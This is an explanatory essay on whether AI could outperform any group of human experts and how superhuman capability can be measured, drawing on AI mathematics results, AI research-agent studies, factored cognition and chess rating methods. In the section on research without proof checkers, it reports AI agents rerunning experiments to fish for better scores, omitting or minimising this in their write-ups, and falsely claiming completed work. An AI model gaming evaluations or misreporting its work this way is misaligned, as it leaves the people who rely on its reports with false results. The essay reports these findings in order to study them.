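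OpenAI disclosed that it gave the model about 4,000 problems. It reported on 372 and counted 63% of those as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of a typical result at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. That is still very cheap. A mathematician who spent three hours on each of 4,000 major open problems would probably solve none of them. The zeta function result is an exception, because OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure, and it probably took far more computing.

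An earlier announcement was less informative. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems, and no one had made progress on their main questions for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The price is also unclear. Willison took it to be under $2,000 per problem, but the statement Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reads as though $2,000 was the total for finding all ten solutions. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

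These gaps make it debatable how much credit the models deserve, but it is clearer that mathematics has changed, since no amount of prompting had produced such results a year earlier.

### Research questions with no proof to check

AI has done much worse at research whose success no proof checker can confirm. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a new way to improve an already trained language model. People had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes, but neither of the models being tested had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

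GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and left out gains from improper reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's didn't mention them.

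Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the human paper, although both seemed to remember it from their training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the six-point scale of a leading conference, giving one a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

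The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault themselves. Of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance, 9 had expected them not to manage this. But their judgment was poor. They started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

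The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers also acknowledge, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for taking one side in the debate over self-improving AI. Bias could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but it would not explain why both papers exceeded the conference's page limit or why the agents' own automated reviewers kept rejecting them.

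The comparison with people is less even than it looks from the scores. The human authors had spent months on questions that the agents had for six days. More importantly, both studies began with research that had already gone well, whereas open mathematical problems are ones that people have so far failed to solve. Another team of good researchers with the same question and 3,000 hours of computing might also have found nothing. Neither study gave its task to such a team, so the 15% compares the agents only with researchers who had succeeded.

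A larger test had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) collected 135 submissions from nine agents on 15 open scientific problems, and most failed basic checks of integrity. It reports a mismatch between the submitted paper and its code in 90 submissions and false claims of completed work in 68. On a lenient measure that gave credit for coming close, GPT-6 Astra did best, receiving credit for 4 of the 15 problems, while five agents received none. All three studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, and their figures may soon be out of date if progress continues at the pace of the past year.

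Automatic checking probably explains much of the contrast with mathematics. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof, so a model can try again until something passes. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later complained about, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues do not conclude that AI can already recognise good research and only has trouble producing it.

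## The argument that no group of specialists could match a superintelligence

The claim that a superintelligence would beat every possible group of experts has to rest on a definition or an argument. No contest could prove it, since someone could always assemble a larger or better-organised group.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. Their definition makes it automatically true that no group of that size could match a superintelligence, and the open question is whether such a system can exist. Bostrom's definitions compare the machine with individuals, so anyone who uses them has to give a reason for claiming that no group could match it.

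### General relativity and ten thousand physicists

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent it, while Einstein succeeded because he thought at a qualitatively higher level. A company can design every part of a smartphone, by contrast, because that work splits into many pieces, each small enough for one person.

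The example suggests a general argument:

1. Some important tasks are not decomposable, because one mind has to combine many considerations at once.
2. On such tasks, a group does little better than its best member.
3. A machine could do far better than the best member of any human group.
4. So on these tasks, no number of specialists could match the machine.

The conclusion follows if the machine outperforms the best specialist by more than the group does. This was probably true for the five Go champions who lost to AlphaGo. But the argument applies only to tasks that people cannot divide among themselves, so it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would design a better smartphone than a group of specialists.

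General relativity supports the argument less than it seems to. The imagined physicists are average, but a group of specialists could include Einstein. At most, the example shows that many lesser minds may not add up to a better one. It doesn't show that a machine could be as far above Einstein as he was above his colleagues. Einstein also had help from earlier mathematicians, who had developed the geometry he needed, and from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who showed him how to use it. So part of the task could be divided among several people, though perhaps not the idea of connecting gravity with the shape of spacetime.

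### Deadlines shorter than a conversation

A simpler argument is about speed, and it applies even to some tasks that people can divide. A group cannot work together if the deadline is shorter than the time its members need to communicate. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. A chess player moving that fast has no time to listen to advice, so the group can play no better than its best fast player.

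Longer projects have the same problem when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a project has 10,000 such steps and a person needs ten minutes for each. The project will take about 208 eight-hour days, however many people join. A machine that needs one second a step will finish in under three hours.

People can sometimes make up for a lack of time by preparing in advance. Engineers spent years designing anti-lock brakes, which react faster than any driver. But preparation helps only with situations that somebody foresaw, and most chess games soon reach a position that nobody has seen before. The argument from speed is sound, but it matters only when time is short, as in a cyberattack, and not for work such as developing a theory of gravity.

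### A tree of people who never see the whole problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has challenged the idea that some tasks need a single mind. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man called Hugh who owns a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Each Hugh can split a question that is too hard into easier ones, pass them on and combine the answers.

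In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano gives the example of someone who has to say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. Their assistant doesn't know the answer, but does know how much of each dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar), so the person can ask for the two amounts and compare them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a similar principle, by combining solutions to easy subproblems into a training signal for hard problems.

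The factored cognition hypothesis holds that people can solve complex intellectual problems by splitting them into self-contained pieces, each of which someone can do without knowing what the larger problem is. If this worked for every problem, no task would have to be done by a single mind.

A commenter asked Christiano what a tree of people with ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also send each other references to stored work. He said most people were less optimistic. The commenter was too, because he or she thought a day wasn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus.

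This tree would have about 1.1 billion workers. If each worker made one mistake in 1,000 questions, and any mistake ruined every answer above it, the final answer would almost certainly be wrong. Putting each question to three workers and taking the majority answer would reduce the final answer's chance of being wrong to about 1 in 1,000. But the tree would then need 20 trillion days of work, or about seven years from everyone alive with no days off. This method also requires the three workers to make different mistakes, which copies of Hugh might not do.

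Understanding is an even harder problem. Christiano himself imagined using such workers, who have one day each and have never encountered calculus, to write a very good textbook on general relativity. None of them would have time to understand the theory. He thought it sounded hard to spread the understanding across many people who would still have to write individual sentences that explained the theory correctly.

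He also described an artificial task that no such tree can do. Suppose a person's brain holds a yes-or-no answer for every possible string of ones and zeros, and the answers follow no pattern. The only way to get an answer is to read the string to that person, one digit a second. If each copy of the person has N seconds, the copies can answer for any string of up to N digits, but no number of them can answer for a string of N + 1 digits. Christiano wrote that a barrier like this would matter if the hidden information helped people act effectively, for example by making accurate predictions. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse might be a mild example, if it depends on hours of watching that she can't put into words.

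Yudkowsky posed another challenge in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. The only way he could see was for them to carry out the steps of a more intelligent program without understanding it. People can do that in principle, but it would take far too long, as would working out a language model's output by hand.

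Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work, and that he hoped to settle this by experiment. He accepted that a tree of workers can't outdo one person who has unlimited time to think, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried dividing up intellectual work. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* considers how workers who each have 15 minutes might together write a paper that substantially advances research on language processing.

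*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes a 2018 experiment with 103 programmers. The problems combined mathematics and programming, and each would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left the code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 problems and solved four. Each problem got an average of 72 minutes of work, and one person given that long on each problem might have solved many of them.

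Some players spent all ten minutes reading what others had written. One recalled making the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step that required no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On another problem, a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players. Goldhaber and Evans caution that they did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and that players might improve with practice.

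Ought (2019) then switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work. In one experiment (Ought 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims backed by their own quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

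| What the judges had to go on | Correct verdicts | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 69% | 42% | 91% |

These figures overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the results. With another rule, only 55% of verdicts based on the divided arguments were right, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

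The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists, which quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support. The evidence that they were older was scattered through the review, and no short quotation conveyed it. One person reading the whole review could have seen the error in a few minutes, while dividing the work took an average of 32 judgments per argument.

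Ought expected larger trees to do better, and neither experiment tested people with much training. The results also apply only indirectly to specialists, who usually know what a project is for and may have spent decades learning its background. A task would be beyond a group of specialists only if it involved more considerations than any one of them could master in a career.

### What groups achieve over generations

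The history of civilisation is good evidence against the premise that a group does little better than its best member. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together rather than from better brains. Language let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than any individual's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

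Groups also make their members more capable. Inventing calculus took someone as able as Newton or Leibniz, but teenagers now learn it at school. The premise compares a group with its best member at one moment, but over a century a group can train new members who begin where the earlier ones stopped.

The premise is more plausible over the one to ten years that definitions of superintelligence usually allow. Culture also helps machines as well as people. As Evans and colleagues point out, language models learn from the accumulated output of human social thinking, so a machine starts with much of what people have written down.

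### Recognising an idea that nobody in the group could have had

Large numbers help a group most when its members can recognise a good idea. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a particular good idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The group then has to pick that idea out from the others. If no member could think of the idea, adding more people like them won't help, but they may still recognise it when it comes from somewhere else.

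*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes a puzzle that a friend put to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, and the puzzle is to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this kind. Ordinary people could solve the original puzzle by dividing the 451 possible street lengths among themselves and checking each one. They would find house 204 in a street of 288, where each side adds up to 20,706. They might never think of Ramanujan's method, but they could test its answers by addition.

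Experts can understand very hard ideas that they didn't discover themselves. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which suggests that they understood a method their field had failed to find.

Experts recognize good ideas less reliably when they can't test them quickly. In 2016 AlphaGo won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol after making a move that professional commentators suspected was a mistake. A committee of professionals would probably have voted against that move even if one of them had suggested it. A group's performance may therefore depend on its members' ability to judge ideas as well as to invent them.

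### Diminishing returns to intelligence

The premise that a machine could far exceed the best specialist is false for tasks that leave little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, or long-range weather forecasting from imperfect measurements.

More intelligence may also become harder to build. Genewein and colleagues consider a case where each equal gain in capability requires exponentially more computing. They conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each gain needed ten times as much computing as the last, machines would still make one such gain a year. This would be much slower than an intelligence explosion, but the machines' lead would keep growing as long as investment continued.

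Adding people to a group brings diminishing returns too. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people is only about twice as far above the mean as the best of 1,000. The mathematical results of 2026 also suggest that, at least in mathematics, intelligence beyond that of the best living people still brings gains.

### Groups that build tools

Genewein and colleagues allow people only the technology of 2010 because, with no deadline and no limit on tools, people might match a superintelligence by building one.

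Lesser tools are harder to classify. A telescope or a database supplies facts that nobody could gather alone, but someone still has to make sense of them. A simulation also does part of that work, by calculating what the facts imply together. The more a tool contributes to the reasoning, the less a group's success shows about what its members can do. A definition that allows tools has to limit which ones, and any limit will be partly arbitrary.

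### Whether companies are already superintelligent

Some people think that companies or markets are already superintelligent. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* answers an essay in which the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared fears of AI with the behaviour of capitalism. The blogger, Scott Alexander, agrees that a company and an AI could both pursue a goal relentlessly while ignoring much of what people value, but he denies that this makes fears of AI absurd. He notes that stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody infers that people will never build one. Chiang's comparison is also about goals, and a company can pursue money single-mindedly without being more intelligent than its staff.

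In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky proposed a test of ability. A system is efficient relative to a group if the group cannot predictably improve on its estimates or plans. The system can still be wrong. For example, if a share costs $100 and is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 next month, the price is certain to be off by $10, but nobody knows in which direction. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly moves in the shares of large American companies is mistaken.

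In the same way, a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But people should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Yudkowsky uses chess to make the point about plans. If an ordinary player thinks a modern engine has blundered, the player has almost certainly missed something.

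Companies fail this test. Yudkowsky observes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires a bad chief executive or abandons some other mistake that investors had recognised for years. Investors could trade the shares but could not profit from correcting the mistake, so it continued. Markets do better at estimating values, but they do not choose plans. Nobody knows how to set up a market that would design a nuclear power plant so well that no engineer could expect to improve on it.

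However, efficiency differs from superiority. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player is efficient relative to all humanity but can only draw against a careful opponent. KataGo is far stronger at Go than any person, yet people who know its weakness can predict that it will overestimate the safety of a ring of stones. A machine could beat every human group on average and still make errors that people can predict.

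One commenter argued that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything, because it would predict its own errors better than people could and correct them. This is plausible for most errors. But if a superintelligence only has to excel at nearly all tasks, predicting some of its own errors could be among the exceptions. Another commenter objected that nothing important happens at the point where a machine becomes better than people in every way. An AI could be very valuable or very dangerous well before then.

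### The case for companies and markets

Defenders of the idea that companies are superintelligent can reply that no existing machine is efficient in every field either. They can also ask why a superintelligence must be a single mind. Evans and colleagues argue that human intelligence is collective, and that something similar happens inside AI systems. In an earlier study, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems in a kind of internal debate, with questions and checks between different points of view. The models were more accurate when the researchers strengthened this pattern. If a machine's thinking resembles a discussion, it seems unfair to disqualify a company for thinking through discussion.

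The usual tests may also favour individuals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that most AI benchmarks give tasks to a single agent. Such tests would miss much of what an organisation can do. In an example from Imas and colleagues, six coders produce 3.6 units each when they work separately and 5.0 each when they form a firm. In the same model, competition between firms produces the set of firms with the greatest total benefit, even though nobody has worked out what that set is. Real markets are less reliable, but they also coordinate far more knowledge than any one person has.

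A commenter on AISafety.info's article went further and saw no reason why a clever enough organisation of people could not match the depth, or even the speed, of a greater mind. The argument about deadlines rules out matching the speed. Matching the depth is possible in principle, but nobody has shown how to organise people to do it.

These arguments establish that a company can be more intelligent than any of its employees in an important sense, and that having many parts doesn't disqualify a system, but not that a company is much better than the best individual in practically every field, which Bostrom required in 1998. A publisher that wants a great novel has to find a great novelist, because hiring a thousand average ones will not help much. Companies fall even further short of Genewein and colleagues' definition, which would require a company of 30,000 experts to reliably outperform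 the best possible group of about the same size in a tenth of the time.

Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents, and think the idea of a single, godlike machine is almost certainly wrong. Even if they are right, a society made up mainly of AI agents could still outperform every group made up only of people.

### Which versions of the claim survive

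The claim is false in its broadest form. A group can match any machine at noughts and crosses, and with enough time and no limit on tools, it might build a superintelligence of its own.

The claim is almost certainly true for unforeseen problems with very short deadlines. If a team of specialists needs a month to solve a problem that a machine can solve in one minute, adding more specialists won't let the team solve it in a minute.

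In the version of the argument most relevant to science, specialists have several years and ordinary tools, but no advanced AI, and cannot match a superintelligence on problems that they cannot divide among themselves. This is plausible but unproven. Its weakest point is that nobody has a good way to tell in advance which problems people cannot divide. A problem may look indivisible only because nobody has yet found a way to divide it, and mathematicians regularly break a hard theorem into manageable lemmas. If a team without AI independently reproduced a machine's breakthrough within the time allowed, that would refute the claim for that problem. If many well-organised teams failed, the claim would become more likely, but a better way of dividing the work might still exist.

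## Measuring capability when no human does better

If a machine beats every specialist and every team of specialists, further contests with people reveal little more about its ability. Its developers will still want to know how large its lead is and whether the next version is better. Some methods can measure this without a stronger human, but nearly all of them require either an opponent or an answer that somebody can check.

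### Ratings from games between machines

For about twenty years, no human has played chess better than the best engines, so programmers measure engines by having them play each other. They convert the results into Elo ratings, which DeepMind also used for AlphaGo. By the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead can expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99, points per game, counting a draw as half a point.

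In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings, so the scale has no top. An engine that scores 76% against last year's version is rated 200 points above it. Five such steps add up to 1,000 points, without a human playing in any of the games.

For the same reason, games between engines cannot show where people belong on the list. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the results the formula predicts for these games. Putting engines and people on the same scale requires games between them, but few strong players play engines on equal terms.

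Ratings from different groups of players are not interchangeable, even when all the players are human. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives four ratings for one program, a version of the open-source engine Leela that starts the game well behind in material. Based on the same blitz games against people, the program's ratings were 2582 and 2614 on two FIDE (international chess federation) scales, 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. On a single scale, a player rated 3036 would be expected to score 93% against one rated 2582.

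Large gaps are also hard to measure. Ignoring draws, a player with an 800-point lead has a 37% chance of winning 100 games out of 100, and a player with a 1,200-point lead has a 90% chance, so a perfect score is consistent with either lead. Testers avoid this problem by matching engines of similar strength. But when both sides play almost perfectly, nearly every game is a draw and the ratings end up close together.

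The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe each player's strength. The program that researchers trained to beat KataGo won 97% of its games against KataGo, which would put it about 600 points higher. But amateurs beat that program, and KataGo is far stronger than amateurs, so no set of ratings fits all three results.

### How large a head start people need

When a contest is one-sided, the gap in ability can still be measured by the head start the weaker player needs to even the score. In Go, the weaker player gets extra stones on the board. Ke Jie lost a game with two extra stones to Tencent's program Fine Art in January 2018. In December 2019, Lee Sedol won one two-stone game and lost another against the South Korean program HanDol. Three games are limited evidence, but they suggest that a top professional needed at least two stones for an even game at the time.

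In odds chess, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Komodo's 2020 win over Nakamura after giving up two pawns now looks modest. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in which Leela started without a knight, and its *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a third. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reports two blitz matches with Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

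| Grandmaster | Head start | Time limit | Grandmaster's score | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast | 7 | 3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 3 | 15 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Fast | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 2 | 14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4.5 | 9.5 |
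| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20 | 14 |

Navara played against an ordinary Leela network. Programmers then trained networks specially for games that Leela starts without a piece, and Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, lost clearly. By the Elo formula, these results put Leela about 150 points below Navara and then about 130 above Liang. The matches were short, but Lenderman's and Nakamura's results also suggest that Leela improved. A rating list based on ordinary games between engines would not have measured this improvement, much of which probably comes from setting problems that people get wrong.

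Extra time helps people a great deal. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, whose rating was well below Nakamura's, played a match against Leela with an extra knight and an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so he could not lose the match.

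Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) has enough data for a rough estimate of how much extra time helps a human player. Grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2714, scored only 25% against Leela with an extra rook and three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. Much weaker players, averaging 2166, scored 29% with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The formula puts Leela at 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. Over 60 moves, players in the slow games had about 24 times as long, so each doubling of a person's time was worth roughly 130 points. However, the two groups were different people, and most players in the slow games were young, with ratings that probably lagged behind their ability.

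The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in slow games, its engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 who starts with an extra rook, or one rated about 2600 who starts with an extra knight.

These figures depend on the human players' skill as much as the engine's. An engine that is a rook down cannot win unless its opponent makes mistakes, and in Jerusalem no player with an extra rook beat Leela without playing at 97% accuracy or higher, as measured by Stockfish. The scale also has a limit, because an engine with few enough pieces could not beat a competent club player even if it played perfectly. Most work has no pieces to remove, so the nearest equivalent is to give people more time or more colleagues. If they could not solve a problem however much time or however many colleagues they had, no head start would make the contest even.

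### Joining many tests into one scale

Psychologists use a formula like Elo's for exams, with each question in the place of an opponent. In item response theory, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

where a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together, from the record of who answered what correctly.

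Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their method, which they call stitching, depends on some models being tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose a is 1 throughout. An old model scores 50% on an easy test, a middle model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one, and a new model scores 73% on the hard one. The formula puts the middle model 2 units above the old one and the new model 2 units above the middle one, so the new model is 4 units ahead of the old one even though they took no test in common.

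The scale can also extend above the human range if each model shares tests with weaker and stronger ones. This requires no human scores and no single test that covers the whole range. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. Genewein and colleagues consider the method a sound basis for extrapolating AI progress.

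The units are harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, so "twice the score" has no meaning, and they admit that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. The AI Futures Project's doubled gap requires comparing differences between scores. These differences have a meaning within the model, but they depend on the curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. People would also have to take the same tests before anyone could compare a model's lead over the best human with the best human's lead over the median.

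The scale is least certain at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks. The formula gives no finite ability to a model that answers everything correctly until someone adds a harder test, which also needs an answer key.

### Levels based on how many people could do a task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what a question demands instead of inferring its difficulty from scores. They wrote 18 rubrics, covering demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions. Each rubric runs from 0 to "5+". Roughly, a question is at level L if a random group of 10^L people has a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. At level 5, about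 3 people in 100,000 can answer the question.

A model's ability is the difficulty level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with an average mark of 62% on the relevant questions. If the test included many copies of the hardest of those questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also stays the same when new models appear. In item response theory it can change, because every estimate depends on who else took the test.

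Levels can be linked to people only up to just below level 10, because a group of 10^10 would be larger than the world's population. At level 9, about 24 living people could answer.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's level as −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is a base estimated for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and the level is infinite, so all superhuman tasks have the same level.

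Nobody has measured p, even below that point. Romero and colleagues start from public tests such as PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, and ask language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do. Where they could check such extrapolations against real subgroups, the best version had low errors. But a school exam contains little information about tasks that only one person in 100,000 can do.

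Zhou and colleagues propose extending the levels upwards with a second rubric, from 5 to 10 and beyond, for questions that the first one rates 5+. Levels beyond any human's ability would depend on what a task visibly requires, such as longer chains of reasoning. This could work for calculations, where anyone can count the steps, but it is much less convincing for a scientific idea that nobody has had, because nobody knows what reaching it would require. Zhou and colleagues' raters sometimes lacked the knowledge to rate the hardest questions, even though those questions had known answers.

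### Problems that nobody has solved

The human score on an unsolved problem is zero, so any correct solution exceeds it. The difficulty is checking the solution, but some problems ask for an object that is hard to find and easy to test, such as the factors of a large number. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 such problems, most of them unsolved.

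*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the drawbacks of such problems. Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof rather than an object. When a problem does ask for an object, the object may not exist, in which case nobody can pass. Epoch AI, which has a set of 50 such problems, estimates that 10–40% of them are unsolvable. It withdrew two in July 2026 because its checking programs might have rejected correct solutions.

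In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, a model has to prove or disprove 68 of Erdős's open problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected the 68 from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

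This design makes prompts, costs and failures public, whereas company announcements, including OpenAI's October batch, have left some of these partly unknown. However, the scores are too low to rank the models, just as scores of 100% for every model would be too high. A model with a true success rate of 3% would solve none of the 68 problems about one time in eight.

Scores vary more on easier open problems, but those problems may matter less. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and Adamczewski and Bloom doubt that all of them are mathematically important. Scores also depend on how long a model keeps trying. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) reports that AI agents tended to give up on open problems before making real progress, so a low score may reflect how the evaluators ran the model as well as what it could do.

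Solving an open problem shows that a machine is ahead of people on that problem, but not how far ahead. Nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous one may need only a small change to a known method. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if it must first write out standard results missing from Lean's library. Each problem is useful only once, because later models may have seen the published solution in training.

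### Contradictions as evidence of error

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a machine has made a mistake without knowing the correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by using questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of those figures is wrong whatever the result, because the team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage.

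The main test was on the chess engine Leela, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating a board with no pawns does not change who should win, and neither does swapping the two sides' positions. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating. Making the best move should not change it either, so Leela's rating should hardly change after the move it recommends.

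| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings more than 0.1 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 positions. In each, Leela's ratings of what was really the same position differed by more than 0.5, so at least one rating was wrong by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero.

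When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did. A low failure rate on random positions therefore gives little assurance against an opponent who looks for weak points, as KataGo's opponents did.

The method also works where machines are not yet superhuman. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records did not always improve from year to year, though a record can only get better. They also found that GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after they added crimes to the suspect's criminal record.

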